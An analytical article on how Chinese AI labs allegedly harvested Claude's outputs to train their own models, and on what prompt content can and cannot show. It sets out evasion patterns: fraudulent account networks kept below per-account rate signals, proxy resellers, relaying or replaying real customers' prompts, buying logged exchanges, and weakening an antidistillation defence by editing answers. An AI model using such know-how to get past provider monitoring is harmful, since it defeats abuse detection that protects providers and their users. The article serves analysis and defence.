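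Bans are the most serious risk for a company that resells access or runs an application for many customers, because one harvester among its users can get the whole account banned. On 20 October, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let such a company identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without restricting the others, and the company can see which customers are restricted. The profiles also let the provider compute statistics for each customer instead of only for the reseller as a whole. But they depend on the reseller to report its customers honestly, and a proxy service that sells access to harvesters has a strong incentive not to.

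## What prompt content cannot show

A harvester's prompts usually reflect its training recipe, even when a proxy service hides who sent them. But in several cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, ordinary people had written the prompts for their own purposes, and the harvester wanted only the answers.

### Other people's questions

According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude over ten days, showed the users Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan, so each account sent an average of fewer than six a day. One user wanted to know whether a person in surveillance footage from Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Another was building an internal system for a large state-owned company.

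A content detector would have correctly classified the prompts as requests for help with work. A careful reader might have wondered why an account in Singapore had footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and suspected that somebody was reselling Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it. But nothing in the request indicated that anybody would train a model on the answer. Prompts recognisable as capability harvesting appeared only when Moonshot went back to Claude to recover the hidden reasoning behind saved answers.

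DeepSeek searched incoming requests for strings that identified coding tools, and used them to find the users whose requests it forwarded. Requests written for Claude Code look like those of Anthropic's paying customers because the same software composes them. Anthropic did not say how many of the more than 12 million exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in July were forwarded requests.

Xiaomi took saved sessions between its customers and its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude, but did not use Claude's answers to serve those customers. It sent the requests through over 1,500 accounts, at about 13 per account per day, and the sessions were in at least a dozen languages. A replayed session may differ from a live one in that its earlier replies came from another model. A provider that keeps its model's replies could check for this, but honest developers also switch models mid-conversation.

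Xiaomi's other requests were easier to recognise. It had Claude reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts and write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. Most of the replaying began just as an extended free trial of one MiMo model was ending. Based on that timing, Anthropic thinks Xiaomi may have offered the trial to attract sessions worth replaying.

SenseTime bought recorded exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The exchanges came from people using Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Because these people had no connection to SenseTime and Claude had answered them before SenseTime bought the exchanges, no test of their prompts could have led to the buyer. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Those requests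 could have described the pipeline openly, though Anthropic does not explain how it learned of the purchases.

**MiniMax** set up a reseller through a shell company, so the prompts again came from the reseller's customers. The evidence here is about the business. The shell company does not disclose its owner and sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax probably built the service to harvest exchanges. A simpler explanation for the product range is that customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and need a reseller only for American ones. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but an unauthorised reseller would have reason to hide its owner even if it kept no answers.

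Anthropic describes how it finds such operations only in general terms. It uses metadata and irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to proxy networks, then tries to trace the activity to one organisation before banning the accounts.

In some cases the model's developer does not have the prompts. CNAS points out that when somebody uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share inputs and outputs with the companies that develop the models. Amazon could look for signs of harvesting in that traffic, but Anthropic may see little or none of it.

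### How few examples can be enough

A harvester that writes its own prompts may also leave little evidence if it needs only a few of them. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 817 mathematics problems with carefully chosen solutions. Its score on a 2024 competition exam rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning the original model instead on 100,000 examples from a popular collection with shorter solutions lowered its score to 6.5%.

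Even if 817 prompts all arrived on the same day, they would be about one in 120,000 requests on a service that receives 100 million a day, which leaves very little signal for statistical tests to detect. Someone who runs a mathematics benchmark once may send more than 817 prompts.

*LIMI* (2025), from the same research group, extended the idea to agents. Training on 78 examples raised the open model GLM-4.5 from 45.1% to 73.5% on the group's own test of long tasks. Each example recorded a whole working session, averaging about 42,000 tokens, so collecting one takes many requests.

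These results depend heavily on what the student model has already learned. Ye and colleagues argue that their Qwen model had learned most of the mathematics in pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) and that the examples mainly taught it how to use that knowledge. Their own comparison supports this, since an older Qwen model of the same size reached only about 10% on the exam after the same training.

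Lambert says a fine-tuning set for a strong general model usually has around a million prompts. He thinks distillation is probably most useful when a developer enters a new domain and needs a first set of good answers, though much work remains after that. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US laboratories are far ahead. A harvest for that purpose could be much smaller than a million prompts.

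Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the disclosed campaigns collected. It doesn't say how many, and the campaigns ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, so the number could still be large. The finding suggests that a provider that cuts off a campaign halfway may be too late to prevent much of the benefit.

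### Which harvesters the signs can reach

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe a harvester along three dimensions:

- The **query budget** $Q$ is the total number of requests it can send to the teacher.
- The **data budget** $D$ is the number of different prompts it has.
- The **interface profile** $P$ describes what the service lets it send, what the provider does to the response, and what comes back.

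The framework was developed for defences that alter a model's answers to make them worse training material, but it also helps explain when prompts show signs of harvesting. A large query budget produces enough traffic to test for repetition and coverage. If $Q$ is larger than $D$, the harvester can ask the same questions several times, which is another form of repetition.

The data budget matters because good prompts are expensive to produce at scale. Prompts generated by a program tend to show templates or an unusual mix of tasks. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi avoided the expense by using prompts their customers had already written, which had all the variety of real work.

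A service's interface determines what a harvester has to ask for. If a service returned its model's full chain of thought with every answer, a harvester could collect the reasoning by asking ordinary questions. If the service hides the reasoning, the harvester has to ask for it, which makes some harvesting harder to do and easier to detect.

| Harvester | Query budget | Data budget | Signs in the prompts |
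|---|---|---|---|
| Generates a large training set with a program | Large | Large | Prompt families, unusual coverage |
| Collects many answers to each problem | Large | Small | The same questions again and again |
| Wants hidden reasoning or grades | Any | Any | Often visible in a single prompt |
| Wants a small set of plain answers | Small | Small | Few or none |
| Relays or replays customers' requests | Large | Large | Few, unless it also asks for hidden reasoning |
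| Buys recorded exchanges | None | None | None |

The last row falls outside the framework, which counts the harvester's own requests. The framework sets no limit on what the harvester does after receiving a response, because the provider cannot limit it. Libon and colleagues show why this matters in their tests of antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from them. Earlier tests had assumed that the harvester would train on the answers unaltered. When Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from the answers before training, the student's accuracy rose significantly. The deletion required no extra requests, so the prompts could not have revealed it.

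### From unusual prompts to a trained model

The disclosures usually combine three claims: the prompts were unusual, a named company sent them, and the company trained a model on the answers. An earlier claim can be true when a later one is false. A university group might send the same prompts as a harvester, and a company might collect a million answers but abandon the project before training a model.

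The provider's logs can support the claim that prompts were unusual, although even good detectors flag some innocent traffic. The evidence for the other two claims varies considerably between the published cases:

| Case | Evidence for who sent the prompts | Evidence for training on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | Request metadata that led to particular researchers | The kind of request, such as grading with rubrics |
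| Moonshot, February | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff | The kind of request, such as reconstructing reasoning |
| MiniMax, February | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans | The same timing, since a MiniMax model was then in training |
| Alibaba, September | Attributed with "high confidence", without details | Anthropic names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the students but does not say how it knows |
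| Zhipu, September | Attributed with "high confidence", without details | Anthropic says Zhipu "likely" used the outputs throughout its training |

Anthropic identified the companies in its February disclosure mainly through metadata. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its September accusation against Moonshot. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, places the accusation amid rising tension between Washington and Beijing over AI.

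The prompts may have contributed more than these examples suggest, because several of the companies also used Claude as an engineering assistant. Alibaba used it to help with internal infrastructure for developing models, and SenseTime used it to help with training runs. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu's employees gave up on its Fable model and moved to Opus 4.6 because they considered the safeguards on Opus weaker. Anthropic very likely learned this from something the employees wrote. A message in which an engineer names the model being trained is much stronger evidence than a million mathematics problems. But Anthropic has not published any such messages, so outsiders cannot judge them.

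Outsiders also have no good way to test whether training took place or how much it helped. As CNAS explains, a direct test would require training the accused company's model twice, once with the harvested data and once without it. Only the company has the starting model and its other training data, and at full scale the test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software engineering than in abstract puzzles, which is consistent with distillation but also with a decision to spend limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

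Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text, because a student model trained to predict that text picks up its frequent phrases. If he is right, the behaviour is evidence about the training data, but it does not identify who collected the text. A company could have harvested it, bought it or found it on the public web. Dates can help rule out a claim, as they do for some of the teacher-student pairs in the joint advisory.

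Better evidence about the relayed requests may come from China. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the country's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that Alibaba's larger campaign is not the focus. The regulator is concerned that sensitive data may have reached Anthropic, so it may have no interest in what the companies did with Claude's answers. But unlike Anthropic, it could demand the companies' records of which requests they forwarded.

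### The sceptics and the replies

The accused companies have said little. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Moonshot declined to comment on the relayed requests and that DeepSeek did not respond to a question sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. Companies that face possible sanctions have reason to keep quiet whether or not an accusation is true.

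In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used outputs from Claude Fable 5 in its Kimi K3 model, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Shen reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

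Fifteen days would leave time for a little fine-tuning at most, and Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's September report gives Kratsios's version little support. It describes the campaigns as aimed at Opus-class models and mentions only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. But Xian's argument does not apply to those older models, and some of the May to July exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot could have come early enough to be used in training K3.

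In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry calls distillation a normal and neutral technique and says that US companies have themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Anthropic does not dispute that the technique is normal. Its head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models and objects to rivals doing it without permission, according to 林. The ministry's comparison leaves out permission. The Chinese models in question are open, and many open licences allow distillation. The ministry's complaint that the accusations lack evidence is stronger, at least on the public record.

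Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading companies. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in limiting its competitors, which is a reason to ask for evidence but does not make the accusations false. Tian's connection to SenseTime is a reason to treat his claim with the same caution, since Anthropic accused the company less than three months later.

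In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert accepts that some Chinese laboratories are abusing access to American models and says that stopping them is important, but he objects to the name "distillation attacks" because it could discredit a technique that universities and small companies depend on. The newsletter Latent Space carried a discussion between Lambert and the researcher Sebastian Raschka, and it lists why API traffic "cannot easily reveal training intent" among the topics they discussed.

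His main doubt is how much the harvested data helped. In his February post, he estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, and he agreed that it could meaningfully improve a model. But he warned that quantity is a crude measure, because answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

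On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The amount of new text was probably far smaller, since a coding agent typically resends much of the conversation at every step. Even so, Lambert's February estimates are not grounds for dismissing the campaigns Anthropic disclosed later.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data is mostly a starting point for later training, and that the largest gains in capability come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The essay also says that Zyphra prefers distilling from models to paying human experts, because distillation is much cheaper for similar quality. Distilled data can therefore save a developer a good deal of money even if most of the improvement comes later. Harvesters can also use a model to help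 with the later stage, as Zhipu did when it had Claude write tasks and tests.

CNAS replies to sceptics that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to run such large campaigns without benefiting from them. This is a fair reason to think the companies expected a benefit. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the benefit, particularly since stolen cards and access keys may have made the exchanges cheap.

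Both sceptics and accusers depend on what providers have found and chosen to publish. In June, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that laboratories inside large Chinese technology companies have less need to distil because they can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic had not publicly caught any of them. By September, Anthropic had accused Alibaba and Xiaomi. Xiaomi's replaying took place in March and April, before the essay appeared.
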